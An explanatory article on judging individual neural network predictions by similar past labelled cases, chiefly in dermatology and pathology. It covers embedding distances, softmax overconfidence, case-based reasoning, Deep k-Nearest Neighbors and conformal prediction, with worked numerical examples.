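# Similar past cases as support for individual neural network predictions

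## What does it mean for past cases to support a prediction?

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the possible diagnoses for a photograph of skin. One way to check a single prediction is to look up similar past cases stored with their known outcomes, called labelled cases. The support for a prediction is the degree to which the outcomes of similar labelled cases agree with it. Most research on the method concerns medicine, where archives of cases already exist and a wrong answer can harm patients.

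Suppose a dermatologist photographs a dark patch on a patient's back through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that removes glare from the skin. A network classifies the patch as melanoma with a probability of 95%. The screen also shows the 50 most similar lesions in the clinic's archive, each with its biopsy result. Tools of this kind exist. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018) retrieved similar skin images and used the most common label among them as the diagnosis.

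Suppose all 50 lesions closely resemble the new one and biopsies found melanoma in 48. The network had classified all 50 as melanoma, so it was right 48 times. The dermatologist then has good reason to take the prediction seriously.

If the 50 lesions were just as close but only 27 were melanomas and the other 23 were harmless moles, a probability of 95% would look too high. How worrying this is depends on how the network classified those 50 lesions. If it classified them all as melanoma, it was wrong on 23 and apparently cannot tell the two groups apart. If it classified them all correctly, the mixed labels may only mean that the new lesion lies near a boundary between melanomas and moles that the network has so far drawn well.

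Finally, suppose all 50 were melanomas and the network had classified every one correctly, but even the nearest is ten times further from the new lesion than archived lesions usually are from their own neighbours. Their agreement then gives the prediction little support, because a search for the 50 nearest cases returns 50 cases however far away they are. The patch could be a tattoo, or a rare tumour that the archive does not contain.

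Whether past cases support a prediction depends on three questions: does the new case resemble past cases, do the similar cases carry the predicted label, and was the network right on them? A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the others. The network's accuracy on similar cases is also weaker evidence if they come from its training set, the labelled cases it learned from, because training adjusts the network to get those cases right.

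Baselli, Codari and Sardanelli (2020), in *Opening the black box of machine learning in radiology*, described nearly the same situations for medical scans. A new scan may fall among many past cases that share a label, among many with conflicting labels, or in a region with hardly any past cases. They took conflicting labels as a sign of low confidence, and a lack of past cases as a sign that training did not cover such scans. They illustrated their proposal with a theoretical example but did not test it. Other methods, some older, summarize some of this information in a single number. One example is credibility, the share of held-out labelled cases that fit the earlier cases no better than the new case does.

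### Closeness inside a network

Finding similar cases by computer requires a precise definition of "similar". A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. A list that represents the input inside the network is called an embedding. Researchers often take it from the last hidden layer, just before the output, because the network computes its final answer from those numbers. Two photographs may differ in almost every pixel and still have nearly the same embedding.

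The nearest neighbours of a new case are the stored cases whose embeddings are closest to its own. A program finds them by computing the distance from the new embedding to each stored one and keeping the *k* closest cases. The distance is commonly Euclidean, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two embeddings' coordinates. In the skin lesion example, *k* is 50.

The same procedure can also classify cases without a neural network, by finding the *k* nearest cases and predicting their most common label. *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions*, an article on cancer care, gives an example with *k* = 7. Four of the seven masses nearest to a new one were benign, so the model predicted that the new mass was benign. The seven were at an average distance of 4.5, compared with 10.2 for the training data as a whole. By this measure, the new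 mass was similar to past cases, but a four-to-three majority is weak support for the prediction.

### Why the output probability is not enough

The figure of 95% may seem to cover all this already. It comes from a formula called softmax. For an input *x*, the network computes a score *f*ₖ(*x*) for each of *K* classes, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

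With two classes, a gap of about 2.9 between the scores gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 95%. The formula doesn't account for how many training cases resembled *x*. On familiar inputs, the result can still be a sound estimate of each class's probability, because training pushes it in that direction, but far from the training cases there are no data to correct it.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a network built from ReLU units can assign a probability near 100% to a class even when the input is far from its training data. ReLU units are a very common component that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score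 is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays in one region, where each score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the highest score and the others then grows without limit, and the softmax probability of the highest-scoring class approaches 100%. With two classes, for example, doubling the gap between their scores from 2.9 to 5.8 raises that probability from 95% to 99.7%.

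The proof needs only a mild condition, roughly that no two classes' scores change identically within a region. It does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and so cannot be scaled up forever. Where it does apply, rejecting low-confidence answers offers no protection, because the network's confidence on the scaled-up inputs is high.

Hein and colleagues also analysed an older design, the radial basis function network, which computes its scores from the distances between the input and stored training points. Far from all of those points, every score shrinks towards zero, so softmax gives each class about the same probability, which is 50% with two classes. The radial basis function network has this property, which the ReLU network lacks, because it uses distance to past cases in its calculation.

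Image classifiers can misdiagnose skin conditions that were absent from their training data. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports on a 2019 contest in which 64 teams trained algorithms on eight skin conditions. The organisers added images of other conditions to the test set, which the algorithms could assign to a ninth category, "not trained". The algorithms classified these images correctly 6% of the time, compared with 26% for expert dermatologists, although they beat the experts in most of the familiar categories. The 25 best algorithms classified 47.1% of the unfamiliar images as malignant. These figures do not measure how confident the algorithms were.

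The algorithms in that contest are now old, but the problem remains. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) still treats high confidence on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data, as a problem that needs new methods. A common remedy is to train the network on artificial examples of such inputs and penalise it for answering them confidently. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites a decade of papers warning against treating softmax output as the model's confidence.

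### Evidence for a prediction and an account of its cause

The dermatologist might want to know whether the diagnosis of melanoma is likely to be right, and also what led the network to it. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) uses two older terms for this distinction. Justification concerns why an answer is good, and transparency concerns how the system reached it. Either is possible without the other. For example, a complete record of every multiplication inside the network would show how it arrived at "melanoma", but the record would be just as complete if the answer were wrong.

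Similar past cases primarily help justify a prediction, and they may not show what caused it. Suppose surgeons at the clinic draw pen marks around suspicious lesions and the network has learned to react to the ink. The 50 nearest neighbours might all be marked lesions, nearly all of them melanomas. As long as the surgeons keep marking lesions this way, these cases are real evidence that the prediction is right. But a dermatologist who looked at the 50 pictures and concluded that the network had recognised an irregular border would be wrong about the cause.

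For the cancer model that took a vote among seven neighbours, the two matters coincide because the vote is the computation. An ordinary neural network makes a prediction without looking up past cases, and separate software finds the neighbours, often afterwards. In *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) accept that the internal mechanisms of networks give little evidence of whether decisions remain grounded in training cases, but they identify conditions under which the margin behind a decision splits into contributions from individual cases, some in favour and some against. Where those conditions hold, cases can provide some information about the decision itself, but showing this takes a mathematical argument about the network, which a list of neighbours does not provide.

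Much of the literature uses "explanation" both for accounts of a model's internal reasoning and for other information presented with a prediction. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), on medical imaging, defines explainability as a model's ability to translate its internal reasoning into a form that people can understand. But its examples include displays of similar inputs and confidence ratings, neither of which need reveal anything about that reasoning.

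Feature attribution, the best-known attempt to describe the cause of a prediction, scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. For images, the result is usually a heatmap with the most important areas in bright colours. Baselli and colleagues show one for a network that detects calcium deposits in the arteries of the breast. The heatmap highlights the right area, but an untrained viewer still struggles to see the deposit there until an expert outlines it. Baselli and colleagues argue that a heatmap shows where the network found something but not why that area led to that label, and they propose using similar past cases, annotated by experts, to help explain why. Researchers also dispute how faithfully attributions reflect what happens inside a network.

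### Other explanations that use examples

Showing similar cases is one of several methods called "example-based". *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) sorts these methods by the relation between the example, the new input and the model.

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) define prototypes as instances that represent groups of similar examples, and note that they can illustrate a single prediction or summarise a model. In the stricter sense, a prototype is a stored example, or part of one, that a model is built to compare new inputs with. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes a "this looks like that" network of this type. It matches parts of a new image to patches from training images and adds up the similarity scores to reach its decision. The comparison is therefore part of the computation, as it is in a vote among neighbours.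 A clinic could show every patient the same few prototypes of melanoma, whereas the 50 nearest neighbours change with each lesion.

An influential training example is one whose removal from the training data would noticeably change the prediction. Researchers usually estimate this effect mathematically, because retraining the network without each case in turn would take too long. A past case can be similar to the new one without being influential. If the archive holds 50 nearly identical melanomas, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, although together they support the prediction strongly. A lesion that the clinic kept out of training has no influence on the network, but its biopsy result can still count as evidence.

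A counterfactual is an altered version of the input that would receive a different prediction, and the alteration should be as small as possible. *Artificial intelligence explainability* gives the example of a counterfactual that could indicate what would have to change in a hospital patient's condition or treatment to permit discharge. Some methods search the training set for the closest real case with a different prediction instead of constructing an artificial one. For the lesion, that might be a mole that looks almost the same but that the network classifies as benign. It would show the dermatologist how close the lesion is to the network's border between benign and malignant, but not how often lesions like this one turn out to be cancer.

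### Origins in case-based reasoning

Arguing from stored cases is older than modern neural networks. Case-based reasoning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving relevant past cases and adapting their solutions. *CBR in Context* (Leake, 1996) traces much of the field's inspiration to Roger Schank's work on how one experience reminds people of another. Lawyers reason similarly when they argue that a client deserves a tax deduction because earlier taxpayers in the same position received it.

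According to Leake, the approach assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that the same types of problem tend to recur. Both assumptions also apply to the skin clinic. If lesions that the network represents similarly had unrelated diagnoses, the neighbours' labels would be useless, and if new lesions rarely resembled old ones, there would usually be no close neighbours to consult.

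Leake also argued that users would accept case-based systems more readily than neural networks, which could not explain their decisions, or rule-based programs, which had to cite rules that a user might not understand or accept. A case-based system, he wrote, could offer "compelling support" by showing the actual cases behind its answer. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) quoted this passage in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, where they attached past cases to other kinds of model, including neural networks. Part of the argument still applies to these models, since the cases really happened and few users will doubt them. But Leake was writing about programs that derived their answers from the cases they displayed, and a neural network does not derive its answers from an archive attached to it. Nugent and Cunningham also warn that the measure of similarity can contain expert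 knowledge that a novice lacks, so the novice may not see why a retrieved case is relevant.

In 1999, Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed a way to connect the two, using a network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. As Keane and Kenny describe the method, it measured the Euclidean distance between the network's hidden-layer activations for a new patient and those for every training patient, then presented the closest as the explanation. The measure of similarity thus came from the trained network itself. Caruana and colleagues thought this well suited to medicine because doctors learn to interpret cases through training and clinical practice. They did not publish detailed results or user trials. When Keane and Kenny reviewed the field twenty years later, they found fewer than five papers that had adequately tested with users whether cases make a model easier to interpret.

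## How are similar cases found?

To make its archive searchable, the skin clinic runs every stored photograph through a trained network once and saves the resulting list of numbers, called an embedding, with the lesion's biopsy result. When a new patient arrives, the software embeds the new photograph with the same network, sorts the archive by distance from it, and shows the dermatologist the closest matches. If the clinic retrains or replaces the network, it has to recompute every embedding, because the third number in one network's embedding has no fixed relation to the third number in another's.

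SMILY, a search tool for pathologists (doctors who examine tissue samples), follows these steps. It uses a general-purpose pretrained network, not one built for pathology, to turn each tissue image into an embedding of 128 numbers. It then shows about 15 neighbours per page, with their diagnoses (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019, *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*).

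The clinic therefore has to choose a network, a layer, a distance and a search method. Different choices can return different cases, so a finding such as "48 of the 50 nearest lesions were melanomas" applies only to the choices that produced it.

### Choosing the network and the layer

If the embeddings come from the diagnostic network itself, the neighbours are lesions that this network represents similarly, so how often it was right about them is directly relevant to the new prediction. But the network's flaws, such as reacting to pen marks, also affect the search. A general pretrained model may not share these flaws, though it may group photographs by lighting or camera instead. Its neighbours would also be the same whichever diagnostic network the clinic used, so they cannot show how that network represents the lesion.

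Within one network, the software can compare cases at any stage from input to output. Poché and colleagues point out that distances between raw inputs, such as pixels, contain no information about the model. The usual choice is the last hidden layer, which training shapes to separate the classes, so it may discard differences that don't help to separate them. For example, a network trained only to separate benign from malignant lesions may represent warts and moles similarly, because both are benign.

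The comparison can even use the model's output. *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, by Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues, uses logistic regression, a simpler classifier than a neural network, to classify faults in steel plates. One of its measures is the Euclidean distance between the class probabilities that the model assigns to two cases. With two classes, two lesions that both received 95% for melanoma would be at distance zero. Such a match is closely tied to the prediction, but a dermatologist might see no resemblance between the lesions.

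### Choosing the distance

The main alternative to Euclidean distance is cosine similarity, which measures whether two embeddings point in the same direction and ignores how long they are:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The dot product $a \cdot b$ multiplies the two embeddings coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The length $\|a\|$ is the Euclidean distance from *a* to zero. Some methods use the dot product alone as a measure of similarity. Suppose a network represents a new lesion by just two numbers, (2, 2), and the archive holds three lesions:

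| Stored lesion | Embedding | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | (3, 1) | **1.4** | 0.89 | 8 |
| Melanoma | (6, 6) | 5.7 | **1.00** | 24 |
| Wart | (12, 2) | 10.0 | 0.81 | **28** |

Each measure picks a different nearest neighbour, and each neighbour has a different diagnosis. Euclidean distance picks the mole. Cosine similarity picks the melanoma, because (6, 6) points in the same direction as (2, 2). The dot product picks the wart because its embedding is so long, even though the wart is the worst match on the other two measures.

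Whether a similarity measure should take an embedding's length into account depends on what the length represents. Most classifiers compute their final scores as weighted sums of the last hidden layer's numbers plus a constant. Tripling an embedding's length therefore roughly triples the gaps between the scores, and softmax turns larger gaps into more extreme probabilities. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it treats a borderline melanoma and an obvious one as the same case if their embeddings differ only in length. If the software first rescales all embeddings to length one, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank the archived cases in the same order.

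### Exact and approximate search

An exact search compares the new case with every case in the archive. For 100,000 images, each represented by 128 numbers, this takes 12.8 million subtractions, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second. Much larger archives need shortcuts to keep the search fast.

One way to speed up the search is to sort the archive into groups in advance. Suppose the centre of one group is 10 units from the new lesion and no member is more than 3 units from that centre. Every member must then be at least 7 units from the new lesion. If the software has already found 50 lesions within 5 units, it can skip the whole group and still return the 50 nearest. This relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Olsson and colleagues therefore recommend distance measures that obey this rule, are the same in both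 directions, and are zero only between identical cases.

Approximate search also skips groups that are merely unlikely to contain a neighbour. This makes it faster, but it can miss some of the nearest cases, including ones with a conflicting label.

### Weighting the original features

When the input is a short list of measurements instead of an image, the software can compare the measurements directly and give more weight to those that most affect the network's prediction. Nugent and Cunningham did this for a network that predicted a person's blood alcohol level from weight, gender, last meal, time spent drinking and units consumed.

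The program calculates a separate set of feature weights for each prediction. It makes many altered copies of the new case, changing one feature at a time, and records the network's prediction for each. It then fits a linear model to these results, in which copies closer to the original count for more. The size of each coefficient shows how sensitive the prediction is to that feature near this case. The program uses these sizes as the weights when it searches the training data for the nearest real person.

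In one example, the network predicted a level of 26 for a man of 79 kg who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes. The program retrieved a man of 70 kg who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21. An accompanying text attributed the lower level to the longer drinking time and the smaller amount. For a man who had drunk nothing, the program found that only the number of units mattered. This is correct, because body weight makes no difference to someone with no alcohol in his blood. A single set of feature weights for everyone could not capture this.

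Poché and colleagues note that the approach needs new artificial data for every case, which makes it a poor fit for large numbers of cases or for inputs with many features, such as images. Olsson and colleagues object that no theory justifies using regression coefficients as weights in a similarity measure.

Keane and Kenny looked for systems in which a network makes the predictions and a separate case-based program retrieves cases to explain them. The program works from the same data as the network and uses weights derived from it. They checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers describing 21 systems. The earliest, from a South Korean group around 1999, used one set of weights for all cases. One of the group's methods weighted each feature by setting it to zero, measuring how much the network's prediction changed, and averaging the change over the training data.

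The group later found that weights tailored to each case worked much better, but the method trained a network to produce weights instead of predictions, so it could not explain an existing network. In a newer comparison that Keane and Kenny cite, weights from LIME, which also fits a linear model around a single case, were not appreciably better than using the same weights for every case. The evidence for tailoring is therefore mixed. Another option is to compare the feature attributions of two cases instead of their features, an idea that also appears in work on fraud detection.

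### Testing a measure of similarity

Researchers can measure similarity in many ways, so they need a way to tell good measures from bad. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed three minimum requirements for these measures and applied them to image, text and tabular data.

The model randomisation test, borrowed from research on heatmaps, checks whether a similarity measure depends on the trained network. It ranks the training cases by similarity to a new case twice, once with the trained network and once with a network that has random parameters. If the two rankings are largely the same, the measure does not reflect what the network learned.

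The identical class test requires the most similar training case to have the label that the network predicted for the new case. Hanawa and colleagues considered it nonsensical to justify the answer "cat" with a picture of a dog. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* reuses the test and gives a baseline of 1/*C*, the share of cases in which a random choice passes when there are *C* equally common classes.

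For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two, trained a network to tell the two apart, and checked whether the most similar case came from the same original class. A merged class might contain both cats and lorries, for example, and a cat should still retrieve a cat. They counted only new cases that the network had classified correctly. Average pass rates for some of the measures were:

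| Measure | Identical class | Identical subclass | Passed randomisation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw input | 61.5% | 64.4% | No |
| Euclidean, last hidden layer | 88.0% | 63.1% | Yes |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 88.8% | 63.6% | Yes |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | 57.9% | 28.4% | No |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 87.1% | 73.8% | No |
| Cosine, gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% | Yes |

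At the last hidden layer, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity performed about equally well, while the dot product did much worse. Hanawa and colleagues traced the failures of dot-product measures to a few training cases with extremely long vectors, which were repeatedly chosen as the best match regardless of the new case, like the wart in the example above. The last hidden layer was far better than the raw input at finding cases from the right class but no better at finding cases from the right subclass. This fits the idea that the layer discards distinctions that weren't needed to tell the classes apart, though the subclass scores varied widely between datasets.

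The best measure of similarity compares gradients, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it for choosing cases to show to users. A case's gradient describes how each of the network's parameters would have to change to reduce the error on that case. Two cases count as similar if reducing the error on each would change the parameters in the same direction.

It is a poor choice for measuring support, because the gradient depends on the label. For a simple linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that the measure equals

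$$\cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x')$$

where *x* and *x′* are the two inputs and *r* and *r′* are the errors in the predicted probabilities. The calculation uses the true label for the stored case and the predicted label for the new one. With two classes, the first factor is exactly 1 if those labels match and −1 if they differ. If the inputs contain no negative numbers, as with pixel brightness, the second factor is never negative. No case with a different label can then rank above one with the predicted label. A clinic that searched this way would see 50 melanomas whenever the classifier answered "melanoma" and the archive held at least 50, even if the answer was wrong. Agreement among neighbours is evidence only if the search could have returned cases that disagree.

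### The nearest case and the most persuasive case

Some researchers have looked for the cases that make the strongest argument for a prediction. *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006) uses drink-driving as its running example. Suppose a classifier predicts that a man who weighs 70 kg and has drunk 12 units is over the limit, and the archive holds records of three other men. Similarity on each feature is one minus the difference between two men as a fraction of the feature's range, here taken as 50 kg for weight and 20 units for alcohol. Overall similarity is the average of the two feature similarities.

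| Stored case | Weight | Units | Breath test | Similarity to new man | Similarity to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 kg | 13 | Over | 0.975 | 0.75 |
| B | 75 kg | 9 | Over | 0.875 | 0.90 |
| C | 80 kg | 7 | Under | 0.775 | 1.00 |

A is the nearest neighbour, but he drank more than the new man, so a sceptic could reject the comparison. B was heavier than the new man and drank less, yet was still over the limit, so the new man very probably is too. Lawyers call this an a fortiori ("with even stronger reason") argument. B is persuasive because he lies between the new man and the decision boundary, the line where the prediction changes from "over" to "under".

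C is the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar case with a different label, and he helps to locate that boundary. One of the rules that Cummins and Bridge propose first finds C. It then takes the cases that have the predicted label and are more similar to the new man than C is, and selects the one most similar to C. Both A and B qualify, and the rule selects B because his similarity to C is 0.90, compared with 0.75 for A.

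Cummins and Bridge report an earlier experiment in which an expert preferred a case nearer the decision boundary over the nearest neighbour in eight out of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the new case. In their later study, 30 staff and students compared cases that four rules had selected from the records of 127 people in Dublin pubs. The simplest rule finds the nearest case with a different label, then picks the case most similar to it that has the predicted label. It beat a rule based on hand-designed preferences by 27 votes to 2. But the participants saw only correct predictions, so the study could not show whether such cases would also lead people to accept wrong ones.

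That danger is real because these rules consider only cases with the predicted label, so they could still produce B if most people like the new man had passed the breath test. Cummins and Bridge warn that an explanation that hides the uncertainty of a classification can mislead, and that cases near the boundary are more likely than others to have the wrong label. The argument also depends on knowing that more alcohol and a lower body weight raise the alcohol level. The coordinates of an image embedding have no such agreed direction, so a dermatologist may be unable to see why one melanoma is closer to the boundary than another.

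Doctors have tried a tool of this kind for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children. It advised whether to admit a child to hospital, showed an earlier patient chosen to support the advice, and added a written comparison of the two children. Doyle and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, concluded from a clinical evaluation that these explanations made the tool more useful to practitioners.

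A follow-up found that doctors' agreement beyond chance was lower on whether the earlier case was useful than on whether the tool's advice was right. In *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, Walsh, Doyle and colleagues (2008) asked the emergency clinicians who had treated 109 children, and two specialists who read the records later, to rate the tool's output. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. On whether the advice was right, kappa was 0.49 between the clinicians and one specialist and 0.53 between the clinicians and the other. On whether the earlier case was useful, the corresponding values were 0.36 with one specialist and −0.02 with the other, and kappa between the two specialists was −0.01. Chance alone would have produced 87% agreement between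 the specialists on that question, which left little room for a higher kappa.

One reason for disagreement may be that a past case is rarely nearer the decision boundary than the new case on every feature. In a sample of the output, the tool recommended admitting a baby and cited an older one who had responded better to treatment. Both differences strengthen the argument for admission. But before treatment the older baby's chest had been drawing in moderately with each breath and the new patient's had not, which weakens the argument.

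### Letting doctors adjust the search

Even experts can fail to see why a retrieved case counts as similar. Cai and colleagues found that pathologists lost trust in SMILY, an image retrieval tool, when it returned images that matched on something irrelevant. What was relevant changed from case to case and even from minute to minute. The pathologists also wanted to see similar-looking images with other diagnoses. One called this a "safety net" against missing an alternative, which is a use for nearest unlike neighbours that is separate from persuasion.

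Cai and colleagues added tools that change the search without retraining the network. A pathologist can crop the image to one gland, and the software searches with the crop. The pathologist can also pick a few good results, and the software averages their embeddings and searches from that point. The third tool is a set of sliders for medical concepts such as fused glands, which help distinguish two grades of prostate cancer. To build the fused-glands slider, the team trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of images with fused glands from those without. The direction at right angles to the dividing surface represents "more fused". If *q* is the new image's embedding and *v* is that direction, setting the slider to 0.5 makes the software search around *q* + 0.5*v*. About 20 labelled images were enough to find a direction close to the one learned from all the labelled images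 for that concept.

Twelve pathologists each examined six difficult prostate images, three with these tools and three with an ordinary ranked list. On seven-point scales, they rated the usefulness of the retrieved images 4.7 with the tools and 3.7 without. They also trusted the system more with the tools, rating its capability 6.0 rather than 4.7. All twelve preferred the version with the tools. Their diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions, but Cai and colleagues note that detecting a subtle difference would take a full clinical trial.

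Adjusting the search also changes what the neighbours' labels mean. If a pathologist moves the slider towards fused glands, the search centres on an imagined image with more fusion than the patient's, so more of the retrieved images are likely to show the higher cancer grade. Their labels then describe the imagined image rather than the patient's. One participant worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation" into the results. Cai and colleagues found no sign that decisions got worse, but they warn of confirmation bias, since several pathologists took a growing number of matching images as reassurance that their first guess was right. They suggest the software could point out when an adjustment has strengthened the evidence for a diagnosis the doctor is not considering.

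## How do the labels of similar cases become a score?

The simplest score is the share of a new case's nearest neighbours that have the predicted label. If the network predicts "melanoma" and 48 of the 50 nearest lesions were melanomas, the score is 96%, which anyone can check by counting.

How good a given share is depends on the task. An 80% agreement would be poor on an easy task, where nearly all neighbours usually agree, and good on a hard one. To find out which applies, the clinic has to compute the same share for other lesions whose diagnoses it knows. The layer used to find the neighbours also matters, because neighbours at the last hidden layer tend to agree with the network's answer even when it is wrong.

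### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) dealt with both problems by looking for neighbours at every layer of a trained network and comparing the result with results for held-out cases. They argue for using every layer because an input starts out as a member of its true class, so if the network predicts the wrong class, some layer must have moved the input away from cases of the right class and towards cases of the wrong one. Neighbours whose labels change from layer to layer are therefore a sign that the prediction may be wrong. Papernot and McDaniel also wanted to know why a network is uncertain, because a softmax output split evenly between two labels can mean either that the input is ambiguous or that it is unlike anything in the training data.

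The software stores every training case's embedding at every layer, with the case's label. For a new case *x*, it finds the *k* nearest neighbours at each layer, using cosine similarity and an approximate search. It then tries out every possible label *y* in turn and counts the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity of the new case with that label:

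$$\alpha(x,y) = \sum_{\text{layers}} \left(\text{number of neighbours whose label is not } y\right)$$

To judge whether a count is high, the software needs a calibration set, a group of labelled cases kept out of training. It computes the nonconformity of each calibration case with its true label. Training cases would not do for this purpose, because each would find itself as its own nearest neighbour. For each possible label of the new case, the software then computes a p-value, the share of the *n* calibration cases that fit at least as badly:

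$$p_y(x) = \frac{\text{number of calibration cases with nonconformity} \ge \alpha(x,y)}{n}$$

The method predicts the label with the highest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility, and one minus the second-highest p-value is its confidence. Credibility is high when the predicted label fits well, and confidence is high when every other label fits badly. The predicted label can differ from the network's softmax prediction, in which case the credibility applies to the label based on the neighbours.

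### A worked example

Suppose the skin network has only two layers and two possible labels, melanoma and mole, and the software finds five neighbours at each layer. Nonconformity then ranges from 0, when all ten neighbours have the label being scored, to 10, when none do. The calibration set contains ten lesions, with nonconformity scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9.

A new lesion has four melanomas and one mole among its neighbours at one layer and five melanomas at the other. Its nonconformity is 1 as a melanoma and 9 as a mole. Six of the ten calibration lesions score 1 or more, so the p-value for melanoma is 0.6. Only one scores 9 or more, so the p-value for mole is 0.1. The method predicts melanoma with a credibility of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9. The table compares this lesion with two others:

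| New lesion | Neighbours at each layer | Nonconformity as melanoma | Nonconformity as mole | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 4 melanomas, 1 mole; 5 melanomas | 1 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Mixed | 3 melanomas, 2 moles; the same again | 4 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Remote | 5 melanomas; 5 melanomas | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the mixed lesion, six of the ten neighbours are melanomas. Only two calibration lesions fit that badly, so its credibility is 0.2. Its confidence is the same as the typical lesion's, because "mole" is a poor fit for both. Credibility can be far from the share of neighbours that agree. One lesion has 90% agreement and a credibility of 0.6, while the mixed lesion has 60% agreement and a credibility of 0.2.

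The remote lesion is far from everything in the archive, but its ten nearest neighbours are all melanomas. It gets the highest possible credibility because the calculation uses only the neighbours' labels, not their distances. A photo of a tattoo could get a perfect score for the same reason. Scores that include distance can avoid this problem.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

The comparison with a calibration set comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns almost any measure of nonconformity into lists of labels with a known error rate. The user chooses a tolerable error rate, ε, and the software lists every label whose p-value exceeds ε. At an error rate of 0.15, the list for the typical lesion contains only melanoma. At 0.05 it contains both labels, since the p-value for mole, 0.1, is also above 0.05. At 0.3 the list for the mixed lesion is empty.

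The method assumes only that the cases are exchangeable. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) defines this as every ordering of the cases being equally likely. Under this assumption, the list contains the true label at least 1 − ε of the time. Cases drawn independently from one population are exchangeable. If the clinic's calibration lesions came from adults and its new patients are children, the cases may not be exchangeable, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

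The proof uses the ranks of 11 scores, one for each of the ten calibration lesions and one for the new lesion, all computed with the true diagnoses. If every ordering is equally likely, the new lesion is as likely as any other to have the highest score, so the chance that it fits worse than all ten calibration lesions is at most 1 in 11. The same reasoning applies to every other rank.

Shafer and Vovk illustrate this without a classifier, using 19 numbers between 10 and 22 that a statistician's students produced in 1900 by drawing balls from an urn. They measure nonconformity by distance from the average. The next number has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being the single furthest from the average of all 20. Excluding the values that would make it the furthest leaves a range of 10 to 23, which has at least a 19 in 20 chance of containing the next number. That number was 16.

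*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the guarantee for any model and any score, even when the model fits the data extremely badly. A bad model produces longer lists. A clinic could meet its target with a useless network by listing both "melanoma" and "mole" for nearly every patient, so the guarantee is not evidence that the neighbours are relevant.

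The ranking argument counts the new case among the cases compared, which Papernot and McDaniel's formula leaves out. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, include it by adding one to both the count and the total:

$$p_y(x) = \frac{\text{number of calibration cases with nonconformity} \ge \alpha(x,y) + 1}{n + 1}$$

Here the 1 in the numerator is added to the count, not to the nonconformity. For the typical lesion, this changes the credibility from 6/10 to 7/11, or 0.64, and the confidence from 0.90 to 0.82. The remote lesion's confidence falls from 1.0 to 0.91. This is more sensible because ten calibration cases cannot rule out a label completely. With several hundred calibration cases, the correction hardly matters.

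### Why a credibility of 0.6 is not a 60% chance

A credibility of 0.6 means that 60% of the calibration lesions fit their true diagnosis no better than the new lesion fits its predicted one. It measures how ordinary the new lesion looks with that label. To estimate the chance that the prediction is right, the clinic would have to count how often similar predictions were right, which the formula for credibility does not do.

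The ten calibration lesions illustrate the difference. Suppose the method diagnosed them by their neighbours' votes. The two lesions with a score of 1 would get the right diagnosis with a credibility of 0.6. The lesion with a score of 9 has nine neighbours with the wrong label and one with the right one, so it would get the wrong diagnosis, also with a credibility of 0.6. The lesion with a score of 2 would get the right diagnosis with a credibility of only 0.4. If the clinic had 1,000 calibration lesions in the same proportions, predictions with a credibility of 0.6 would be right two-thirds of the time, and those with a credibility of 0.4 would always be right.

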